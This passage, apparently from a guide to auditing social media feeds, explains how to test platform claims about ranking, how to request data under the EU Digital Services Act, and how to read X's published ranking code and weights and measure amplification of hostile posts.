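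Franck and Peitz call this the inferential gap between a platform's design choices and its objectives. Internal documents might close the gap, but recordings of the feed rarely will. Auditors of the stated objective can avoid the problem by checking whether the feed does what the company promised, without trying to explain any discrepancy.

*Better Feeds*, a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms publish the specific input data and weights they use in designing their recommender systems. It also recommends that they publish the metrics by which they judge long-term value to users, and the results of experiments that keep some users on an unchanged feed for a year or so. Under Article 27 a company can write that comments are an important signal, but the institute's proposal would require it to give the weights, for example that a comment counts for 10 and a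 like for 1. A researcher could then check whether the feed behaves that way. A platform without fixed weights would instead need to publish the rules by which it values each past action.

### Turning a statement into a testable claim

No result could contradict the claim "we show you what interests you" as it stands, because "interests" might mean that people click on a post, watch it to the end or are glad afterwards that they saw it. An auditor has to settle four things before looking at any data.

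- The signal is whatever the company treats as evidence of interest. Say its help page names likes and viewing time.
- The comparison feed is what the same user would otherwise see. Here it is the chronological feed, recorded within the same few minutes.
- The outcome is how the auditor will measure interest. Users rate posts from both feeds as interesting or not, without knowing which feed each came from.
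- The refuting result is the finding that would make the auditor reject the claim. Here, the ranked feed's share of interesting posts must turn out to be less than 5 percentage points above the chronological feed's.

The outcome the auditor measures should differ from the signal the model uses to rank posts. If a model ranks posts by the predicted chance of a like and the auditor then counts likes, the ranked feed will almost certainly get more likes than the feed it is compared with. The auditor would learn only that the model is good at predicting likes.

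Now suppose 400 people each rate 20 posts from each feed. For each person, the auditor takes the share of ranked posts rated interesting and subtracts the share of chronological posts rated interesting. If the average difference is d, the standard deviation of the differences is s and the number of people is n, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

d ± 1.96 × s / √n

With invented results of d = 2 points and s = 20 points, the interval is 2 ± 1.96, or from about 0 to 4. The ranked feed did slightly better, and the difference is barely statistically significant. But the whole interval is below 5, so the claim fails. If d were 8, the interval would run from about 6 to 10 and the claim would hold. If d were 4, it would run from about 2 to 6, which includes 5, so the auditor would need more people, with four times as many needed to halve the margin of error.

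The 5-point threshold is a judgement, and a company that dislikes the result will attack it. The best defence is to publish the threshold beforehand and ask the company what difference it would expect to see. If the company declines to answer, that is also worth reporting.

Usually only the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so if it performs better in the comparison, the cause could be which posts were selected as candidates rather than how they were ranked. Comparing the top posts from followed accounts in both feeds comes closer to measuring the effect of ranking alone.

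The same method works for other promises. The examples below are possible tests of the companies' aims, restated in plain words, and of a common promise about user control.

| Aim | Signal | Comparison feed | Outcome | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the best of what's happening | Likes, replies and reposts | Chronological feed | How many of the day's main events, from a list drawn up independently, appear in the first 50 posts | No more events than in the chronological feed |
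| Help people find videos that give them value | Viewing time and survey answers | Newest videos from the user's subscriptions | Whether users say a week later that a video was worth their time | No higher a share of worthwhile videos |
| Encourage meaningful interactions | Comments and reshares | Chronological feed | Share of comment exchanges that both people call worthwhile | The same share or a lower one |
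| Let users reduce topics they dislike | Clicks on "not interested" | A matched account that never clicks it | Share of posts on that topic over the next week | No fall relative to the matched account |

The auditor would still need to choose a threshold and a sample size for each row. Facebook could have learned something useful from the third test in 2018, when its points system did not account for the content of comments.

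### Applying for non-public data

Checking some claims requires data that never appears on screen, such as the results of a company's own experiments. The DSA has allowed requests for such data since it became law, but there was no procedure for making them until the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. Applications opened on 28 October 2025.

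The delegated act gives examples of what researchers can request. Several would suit a study of polarisation, including records of what individual users saw and how they engaged with it, data used to personalise recommendations, A/B test results, and changelogs for content moderation systems. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users a different version of a feature, so its results could show what happened when a platform changed the weight of replies. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says Article 40(4) also covers internal documentation. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the DSA doesn't name source code, although nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it.

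The steps are as follows.

1. The researchers check whether public data would be enough, then read the platform's data catalogue. Every very large platform must publish one, but a request can go beyond what the catalogue lists.
2. The lead researcher applies through an EU website, the DSA Data Access Portal. The application can go to the regulator in the country where the platform is based or in the researcher's own country.
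3. The regulator in the platform's country decides within 80 working days, or gives reasons for needing longer. For most of the large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
4. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the dates and conditions of access, and publishes an overview.
5. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create serious risks to security or confidential information. Commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions of access but are not automatic grounds for refusal.
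6. If the regulator turns down the changes, the platform can propose mediation, at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part.

A platform could prolong this process by requesting changes and then mediation. The DSA allows 15 days for a request for changes and another 15 for the regulator's answer. The delegated act then allows 5 working days to ask for mediation, 20 to appoint a mediator and 40 for the talks. Including the first 80 working days, the total is 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks, before anyone goes to court.

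Coimisiún na Meán lists seven criteria for applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They must show that the data and time frames they request are necessary and proportionate, and that the research will contribute to understanding "systemic risk" in the EU. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.

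The DSA's list of systemic risks doesn't include polarisation. The nearest entry covers negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, so applicants would have to explain how hostility between voters damages one or the other. A request for all political posts on Instagram would probably fail the test of necessity. Applicants would have a stronger case if they requested the political posts shown to 10,000 randomly chosen German adults in the eight weeks before an election, with each post's position in the feed, and the results of any A/B test in the past two years that changed the weight of comments in the ranking. It would also help to explain why 5,000 people or four weeks would be too few.

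### How the first applications have fared

The largest obstacle so far has been getting an application through. In a September 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers said they planned to apply within a year and expected to submit 602 applications between them, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By 19 May 2026, more than halfway through that year, regulators across the EU had received 49 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), about 8% of the number planned. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

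By mid-September, regulators had still approved none of the applications for non-public data, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (notes in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*). Weller said they were reviewing each application closely, often over several rounds. She also called the platforms' data catalogues highly superficial, which leaves applicants guessing what data exists. A team that wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each.

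*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes why one team's request for TikTok data was rejected. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts under certain hashtags, records of reshares outside the platform, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria.

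Some of the failures were avoidable. The researchers could not prove that they worked full time at Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They also assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but the decision fell under Irish law and the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion. Other failures were harder to foresee. Their data security plans followed the standards that had won them research grants, but the regulator required more. They also applied before much of the official guidance existed.

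Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise treating the application as a legal procedure conducted by the university, involving its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also see a conflict in the rules, because applicants must promise to publish their results, but the data may be too sensitive to share with the reviewers who would check those results. Under Irish law, a refused applicant has 14 days to ask for a review, according to the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

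It is too early to call the system a failure, since some applications were premature and officials were still learning what to ask for. But an auditor who needs results within a year should not depend on it. The team can gather data in other ways while the request is pending.

### Public data and the fine on X

For public data under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform, which decides for itself whether they qualify. X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Snurblog, Bruns's research blog. These figures rely partly on researchers' own reports and show only who was granted access. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's programming interface for researchers as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The Weizenbaum Institute found inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year.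 In December 2025 Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin-based group, reviewed the tools of seven companies and still found significant barriers.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's terms forbade researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process put needless barriers in their way. The case also concerned X's archive of advertisements and its blue checkmark, which the Commission considered deceptive because anyone could buy it.

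The ruling is useful to auditors because the Commission treated obstructing researchers as a breach in itself. However, the fine did not concern how X ranks posts, and the ruling gives no access to the non-public data that would explain the ranking. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying on transparency and data access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). That puts the deadline in January 2027.

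### Other ways to get the data

Researchers used to rely on the companies' free tools to get data. Twitter withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The remaining ways to get data involve trade-offs.

| Route | Coverage | Independence | Legal risk |
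|---|---|---|---|
| Company partnership | Widest: real users, internal data and experiments | Low, because the company chooses its partners and controls the system | Low, within the contract |
| Article 40(4) | Potentially almost as wide | Fairly high, since a regulator decides, though the platform can object | Low once approved, with strict duties to protect the data |
| Article 40(12) | Public posts, but not who saw them | Moderate, because the platform runs the tool | Low if researchers keep to the terms |
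| Data donation | Whatever the platform puts in a user's own data file | High | Mostly privacy law |
| Browser extension | The feed as volunteers see it, usually on computers only | High | Moderate, because companies may object |
| Scraping | Public pages, or what artificial accounts see | High | Highest, since platforms' terms often forbid it |

Only a partnership lets researchers run experiments such as changing the feeds of thousands of people at once, as Meta did with academics around the 2020 US election. But the company still controls the system and can change the ranking during the study, as Meta did with its emergency changes to Facebook that year. Partners should agree in writing that the company will disclose every ranking change during the study and can't block publication.

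In a data donation, users ask the platform for a copy of their personal data, a right under EU privacy law, and pass it to researchers. The files can reach back months or years, so they may show what someone watched before a study began. They seldom include posts that the user scrolled past, or a post's score. A browser extension records what was on the screen, in order, but only from the day the volunteer installs it. Both methods depend on volunteers, who may be more political or less hostile than the average user.

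Companies have opposed browser extensions as well as scraping. In 2021 the research group AlgorithmWatch ended a project in which volunteers recorded their Instagram feeds, after what it described as a threat from Facebook. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of posts. A US judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small organisation may not be able to afford even a successful defence. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act gives researchers in the EU a stronger argument when they collect public data to study systemic risks, if they meet its conditions.

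The routes work best together, and Weller also recommended combining them. To check the claim about interest, researchers would use a browser extension to capture both feeds and ask users to rate the posts. Public data would show how each post performed across the platform. Non-public data, if researchers ever obtained it, could show whether the company's own experiments had similar results.

### Rules outside the EU

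Unlike the DSA, China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to publish the purpose of their algorithms as well as the basic principles and main workings. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launching the service, including the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. In August 2022 the regulator published summaries of a first batch of 30 algorithms, including those of the microblogging site Weibo and of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Companies must also let users turn off personalised recommendations.

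These filings give an auditor an official statement of purpose to test, but the public summaries are brief, and outside researchers have no right to data comparable to the one in Article 40. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values. In Franck and Peitz's terms, ideological influence is partly an objective set by the state, and a feed that meets it could be doing what the law intends.

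The UK's approach is closer to the EU's but less developed. A 2025 law lets ministers create a scheme to give researchers access to platform data, and the Online Safety Act lets the media regulator, Ofcom, demand information from companies. In September 2026 Boutopoulou was still arguing for better access. Meta had recently agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and the UK government expected similar protections for British ones. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work.

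The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40. Senators introduced a bill with a similar aim, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, in 2021 and again in 2023, but Congress did not pass it. The constitutional protection of free speech also limits compulsory disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they forced social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Companies would probably also challenge a rule limited to ranking weights, but it might have a better chance in court because a weight is a fact about a product, not an opinion on a contested subject.

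American lawsuits have revealed information that no European disclosure page contains. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and some become public at trial. This is how Instagram's internal milestones for daily use became known.

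## Checking the ranking code and weights

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Code can help an auditor choose between explanations that fit the same recordings of a feed. If hostile posts keep reaching the top, for example, the code may show that a predicted reply adds a lot to a post's score or that X has no filter for abuse. But published code can be incomplete or out of date, and X has published two separate versions of its system.

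### Six releases in two repositories

A repository is an online store that keeps every version of a program's files. X's older repository dates from 2023 and the newer one from January 2026. These are the main releases up to August 2026:

| Date | Repository | What X published |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Older | Much of the ranking code, with the ranking weights in a separate file |
| July 2023 | Older | A first substantial update |
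| September 2025 | Older | A rebuilt "For You" feed with labels from Grok, but every ranking weight at 0.0 |
| January 2026 | Newer | A rewritten system with a scoring formula but no weights |
| May 2026 | Newer | A version that outsiders can run, and new code for advertisements and for analysing posts |
| August 2026 | Newer | Actual ranking weights and much of the filtering code |

In 2023 X's weights were in a README, a file that explains what a repository contains. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Messing, writing soon after the release, valued a reply at 27 reposts, twice PostEverywhere's figure. X may have changed the number in between, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that the company had already updated the file once. An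 auditor should record which version of a file each number comes from.

X has been slow to update its public code. In March 2023 Elon Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the older repository has had only two substantial updates since its first release. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he promised a new release every four weeks, with notes for developers. A four-week schedule would have produced five releases by the May update, but a copy of the newer repository made after that update contains only three sets of changes.

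In July Musk went further and promised to publish all of X's code "with no exceptions", as The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reported. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. This time X did publish the weights, in a file that Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates to 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* carries a TechCrunch report based partly on an interview with X's head of product, Keith Coleman. The report confirms that the release included the weights and made the public code 10 to 15 times larger.

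Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 version of the older repository. They left out the newer repository because X's help pages still referred to the older one and they had begun work before January. Their findings therefore describe code that X may have since replaced, but their method would work on any release.

### How to trace a feed back through the code

The older repository has about 615,000 lines of code, spread over dozens of services. Reading it in full would take too long and still miss the settings that X stores elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead start at the finished timeline and trace each decision back to whatever produced it. They call this a backwards walk, and it has five steps.

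1. List the components to inspect. The company's help pages and its engineers' posts suggest which parts are live or new. The auditor uses these statements only to decide where to look, because they don't prove what the code does.
2. Open the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each component on the list.
3. Check that the live product can reach the component. A repository may contain old code that nothing uses any more, and the auditor sets this aside.
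4. Trace each input back until it either ends inside the repository or depends on something missing, such as an outside service or a setting stored elsewhere.
5. Put each component in one of four tiers and record everything that is missing. Bekavac and Mayer call the missing pieces dead-ends.

X's spam filter is one of the four that act on Grok's labels. It gets the spam label from a component that reads it from a store of saved labels. The repository contains neither the program that fills that store nor the instructions that define spam for Grok. The filter is off by default, but X can override that setting. So the auditor knows that X built the filter, but not whether it runs or which posts it removes.

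The four tiers describe how much an auditor can see:

| Tier | What the auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The multiplier that lowers the scores of strangers' posts |
| Interface only | A request to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels |
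| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

An auditor should work from one fixed version of the code, because files can change during the audit. Bekavac and Mayer used a version that an independent software archive has also stored, so anyone can check their claims. To see what was new in the 2025 update, they compared the versions before and after it. The update was a single set of changes that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace connections between files, then checked every claim about the code themselves. Using models this way makes a code audit much more practical for a small team.

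### What the 2025 code left out

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 missing pieces on which the live part of the code depends.

| Missing piece | What it would tell an auditor | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | How X predicts what a user will do | Interface only |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | Whether it ranks posts, and how | Interface only |
| The services that match posts to users' interests | How a match affects ranking | Interface only |
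| Settings and data for reputation scores | How reputation affects ranking | Parameter-dependent |
| Grok's prompts and model | How Grok labels a post | Interface only |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | What each label means | Opaque |
| Codes for Grok's topics | Which topic each score refers to | Interface only |
| The source of the evergreen list | What makes a post evergreen | Opaque |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | Which videos X can retrieve whatever their age | Interface only |
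| The source of gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How accounts get them | Opaque |
| The code behind the video carousel | Which rules apply to its videos | Opaque |
| The values of the 30 ranking weights | Which actions X rewards | Parameter-dependent |
| The on/off switches | Which components run at all | Parameter-dependent |

The missing weights matter most for the stated objective. All 30 default to 0.0, which would make the weighted sum zero for every post, so X must load the real values from somewhere else. The code limits the range of each weight. The weight for a report can't be above zero, so a predicted report can never raise a post's score. But 22 of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider can't tell whether X rewards or penalises those actions.

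The third step of the method, checking that the live product can reach a component, prevented a different mistake. The researchers counted 36 references to settings that the 2025 version doesn't define anywhere. All of them were in leftover 2023 code that the new feed can't reach, so they weren't signs of more missing pieces. One setting had let a verified author's post reach a stranger even if nobody in the stranger's network had liked the post or followed the author. Others belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped the check might have reported that X still favoured paying users and suppressed its rivals in these ways.

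The first 2023 release gave paying users an explicit advantage. If an author had a blue checkmark, the code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Those multipliers are gone from the 2025 code, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. The code doesn't show whether this input raises or lowers a post's score.

The 2025 code also includes a label for a post's political inclination, with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is "used only for metrics tracking" and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, multiplier or model input in the release uses it. However, the code can record how many left, right and neutral posts each user received, along with the user's ID. This logging is off by default, and outsiders can't see whether X has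 turned it on.

If those records exist, they would be very useful for studying polarisation because they show how one-sided each person's feed is. They would also be sensitive. Bekavac and Mayer warn that labelling the politics of identifiable people's posts comes close to processing a specially protected kind of data under EU privacy law. The Digital Services Act forbids targeting advertisements by profiling people with such data, and the code can't show whether the counts are used for advertising or for training other models.

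### Scoring two posts with X's weights

The August 2026 release allows calculations with recent weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a technical reading of that code, the ranking model predicts about 60 things for each post, including how many seconds the user will spend on it. This example uses four of these predictions, with invented probabilities.

| | Post A | Post B | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
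|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 0.03 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Repost | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Report | 0 | 0.0005 | −369 | −234 |

With the 2023 weights, post B ranks first:

A = 0.05 + 0.135 + 0.02 − 0 = 0.205

B = 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.02 − 0.1845 = 0.2605

With the August 2026 weights, post A ranks first:

A = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0 = 0.12

B = 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 − 0.117 = 0.073

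Post B could be a provocative political post that people argue with and occasionally report. It loses its lead because a reply now counts for less. The smaller penalty for reports helps it, and B would have stayed ahead if X had changed only that penalty. With the other August weights unchanged, B would rank first only if the reply weight were above 7.35.

The result also depends on very small probabilities. Under the August weights, B ranks below A if its predicted chance of being reported is above about 0.0003. If the model had predicted 0.0002 instead of 0.0005, B would have ranked first.

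X then adjusts the score. The August code multiplies it by 0.75 for posts from strangers and for replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Suppose post A is a stranger's second post and B is an original post from an account the user follows. A's score drops to 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.056, and B ranks first again.

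The reply weight also rises from 5 to 20 on original posts when the user and the author follow each other. This bonus would raise B's score from 0.073 to 0.523. X presumably wants to encourage conversations between friends, but the bonus applies equally to arguments and friendly replies, as Facebook's points did in 2018.

### Why the weights aren't exchange rates

The August weights led to many claims about what each action is "worth". Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link was worth 40 times as much as a like and that a single report could destroy a post. Others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong, and X's code now includes a long comment about the mistake.

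The weights multiply predictions for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Suppose a viewer has a predicted 0.04 chance of liking a post and a 0.0002 chance of copying its link. A like has a weight of 0.5 and copying a link has a weight of 20, so the like adds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the score and copying adds 0.0002 × 20 = 0.004. The like adds five times as much, even though its weight is 40 times smaller. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score.

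The ratios between weights apply to predicted probabilities for the same viewer. Raising the chance of a reply by 0.001 adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a like by 0.01. A thousand reports of a post don't subtract 234,000 points from its score, but they might change what the model later predicts for other viewers or trigger safety systems outside the formula.

Weights from different years are also hard to compare, because whether a penalty rose or fell can depend on what it is measured against. The penalty for a report fell from 369 to 234, and from 738 to 468 times the weight of a like, but it rose from about 27 to 47 times the weight of a reply. The probabilities also come from different models, so the same weight could have had a bigger or smaller effect in 2023. The example above shows what changing the weights can do, but not whether X's real feed became calmer.

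### Language models inside the ranking

X uses Grok to read and label posts, and ranks them with a separate model based on Grok's design. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the README of the newer repository, says that the ranker adapts code from Grok-1, an earlier open-source language model. A ranker of this kind learns from users' past behaviour, so it can favour one sort of post even if no line of code specifies that preference.

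X also says in the README that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The August code still has many heuristics (simple rules that engineers write by hand), including the multipliers for strangers' posts and repeat authors. This doesn't disprove the claim, because "most" is vague, but the company still makes many choices outside the model.

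Reading the code isn't enough to audit the ranking model, so an auditor would also need to experiment. One way is to give the model two inputs that differ only in whether the author has a checkmark, and compare the predictions. Coleman said that outsiders can run the ranker themselves, which should make such tests easier. The results would apply only to the published model, so an auditor would also need to confirm that X uses the same one.

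A different problem with Grok's labels is that their names may mislead. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. A rule in X's newer code, called "negativity", could mislead in the same way. It cuts the score of a stranger's post by 70% when the post has more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or when an unusually large number of people click its link, but it doesn't look at the post's wording. The rule was switched off in early December 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a summary of the latest changes by an X user, Mick.

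Some newer labels could affect political hostility directly. Mick reports that posts labelled as insulting people can no longer reach the "For You" feeds of users who don't follow the author. Another label marks posts that push people to reply, and according to X's description, these posts get no credit for predicted replies. This could remove the reward for picking fights, but it could also penalise a politician who asks voters a genuine question. The effect depends on how Grok distinguishes the two, and X hasn't published the prompts for its Grok classifiers. Mick also couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because its last switch is missing from the public code.

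Publishing the prompts would help, but it wouldn't let an auditor reproduce every decision, because a language model like Grok might label the same post differently when run again. The auditor therefore also needs a sample of the labels X used, which the 2025 code saves. The auditor could then have people of different political views label the same posts to see whether Grok's labels are harsher on one side.

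### Whether the published code is the code that runs

Even a complete repository wouldn't prove that X runs the same code on its servers. X could have changed a setting since publishing the code, or could be testing different weights on different groups of users. Bekavac and Mayer can show that a component is connected to the feed in the published code, but not that it is active in the code X is running.

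Musk promised that independent reviewers would compare the public code with the version in use. As of 25 July 2026, X hadn't named any reviewers or explained how they would work, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (IT之家, 2026).

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, was invited to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Tang warns that publishing the weights alone wouldn't establish which system X had released, and could create a risk of fraud. Tang points to reproducible builds, which some operating systems already use and which let anyone who compiles the same source code get exactly the same file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

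To check whether X runs the code it has published, an outsider would build the program from that code and calculate its hash. An inspector with access to X's servers would then calculate the hash of the program running there. If the hashes matched, the programs would be the same. The inspector would also have to check the ranking model and the settings, because X can alter the feed by changing a weight without changing the program. It would be best to repeat these checks on unannounced dates, since a single check shows only what was running that day.

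Outsiders without access to X's servers can still look for signs that real feeds contradict the published code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code puts suggestions of accounts to follow at position 6 in the feed and any survey at position 12, and it can reuse the same pool of scored posts if the user refreshes within three minutes. Researchers can check all of this by recording real feeds. If the suggestions kept appearing at position 3, those users were probably getting something other than the published version. A complete match would be only weak evidence that X runs the published version, because X could copy the layout and still use different weights.

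X's new "Under the Hood" page lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X has put labels on their account or posts. Researchers could also collect these files from volunteers on the left and right and compare how often each side gets a label that limits its reach. They would need to compare similar posts, since one group of volunteers might break the rules more often. The file covers only what people post, so it can't show what they see in their feeds.

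The weights have kept changing since August. According to Mick, the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 by early December, while the penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps from 43.2 to 55.72. The penalty for a report was still 234. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two more changes to the recommendation algorithm in October. A study that records feeds from September to December would cover several scoring rules, so the researchers should save every public version and note its date.

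### What to request from the company

Bekavac and Mayer suggest using the missing pieces to decide what to ask in requests under the Digital Services Act. The table below combines their suggestions with the checks described above.

| What is unknown | What to request | What the auditor could then do |
|---|---|---|
| How Grok decides on a label | Prompts, label definitions, accuracy figures for each label and a sample of saved labels | Test whether Grok treats similar posts from the left and right alike |
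| What the ranking model has learned to favour | The model in use, or a way to submit test posts to it | Change one detail of a post and compare the predictions |
| Which weights and switches apply | Dated settings for every experiment group | Recalculate scores and see which components ran |
| Which code is left over | A list of the components that the live feed uses | Ignore old code without tracing every connection |
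| What happens to the political labels | The logging setting and a list of the systems that read the records | Check whether X uses them for advertising or training |
| Whether the public code is running | Reproducible builds, and hashes of the program, model and settings | Have an inspector compare them with X's servers |
| When the ranking changed | A public version for each change to the live system | Match recorded feeds to the right scoring rule |

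The dated settings should probably come first. They are lists of numbers and switches, much easier to hand over than a model, and they contain no personal data. X could withhold the thresholds for its safety filters and still disclose the ranking weights.

A team studying an election could ask for the reply, repost and report weights used in each experiment group during the campaign, and the date of every change. To find out how those weights affected real feeds, the team would also need the model's predictions for a sample of the posts X considered, including posts that no user saw.

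## Measuring what the feed amplifies

Ranking weights show how a platform scores posts, but not what appears in people's feeds. To find that out, an auditor records real or artificial users' feeds, labels the posts and compares them with a baseline. The choice of baseline and labels can change the result, so two careful audits of one platform may disagree.

### The amplification ratio

The simplest measure is a ratio:

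A = share of a type of post in the ranked feed ÷ its share in the baseline feed

If A is 1, the type is equally common in both feeds. If A is 2, it is twice as common in the ranked feed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. According to an earlier version of the paper, 46% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38% in the chronological feed, so A = 46 ÷ 38, or about 1.21. For anger, the shares were 62% and 52%, so A is about 1.19.

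As a share of all tweets, hostile ones made up about 11.6% of the ranked feed and 8.5% of the chronological feed, so A rises to 1.36. This ratio also reflects any difference in how much political content each feed contains. Both ratios are legitimate, but an auditor who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more dramatic one, so it is better to choose in advance and publish the choice.

The auditor should also report the difference in percentage points, which here is 3.1, or about three more hostile tweets in every hundred. Ratios can make rare content look alarming. If a type of post rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, A is 4, but someone who sees 100 posts a day would see an extra one only about once a month.

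Ratios also can't be calculated for many individual users, because their ten newest posts include nothing hostile and the denominator is zero. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each person's chronological average from their ranked average, then averaging the differences.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose 10 of the 50 posts in a user's ranked feed (20%) are hostile. This invented example compares that feed with three baselines.

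| Baseline | Hostile posts | Share | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 newest posts from followed accounts | 5 of 50 | 10% | 2.0 |
| All of the day's posts from followed accounts | 60 of 400 | 15% | 1.33 |
| A random sample of posts eligible for ranking | 75 of 300 | 25% | 0.8 |

The ranked feed is more hostile than the chronological one, but less hostile than the pool of candidate posts it was drawn from. In this example, the candidate stage collects many hostile posts and the later stages remove some of them. An auditor who compared the ranked feed only with the chronological one might blame the ranking weights and recommend the wrong fix.

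The chronological feed is the most common baseline because users can often switch to it, but it favours accounts that post all day. In Milli's data, Reuters and the New York Times appeared most often in the chronological feeds, with 532 and 529 appearances, while Elon Musk came first in the ranked feeds, with 1,387. The average ranked tweet had about a quarter as many links as the average chronological one. Some of this gap arises because news outlets post so often, so it overstates any suppression of news by the ranking.

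Past ranking also affects the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and creators may post more of what it ranks highly. If ranking has made everyone's posts angrier, the ratio between the two feeds won't measure that change, because it affects both.

A baseline of all posts from followed accounts doesn't favour recent posts, but it leaves out posts from strangers. In Milli's study, about 43% of the tweets in the ranked feed came from accounts the reader didn't follow. A random sample of eligible posts would be best for isolating the ranking stage, but outsiders can't draw one because only the platform knows which posts were eligible.

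A platform can also compare large groups of users. In 2021 Twitter published an experiment in which it randomly gave some users a chronological feed. According to AlgorithmWatch, ranking favoured right-wing parties' content in the United States, Canada, Japan, France, Spain and the UK, but not in Germany.

### How labels change the answer

Labelling errors usually push the ratio towards 1. Suppose 20% of the posts in the ranked feed and 10% of those in the baseline are truly hostile, so A should be 2. The labeller catches 90% of hostile posts but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

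Ranked feed: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

Baseline: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

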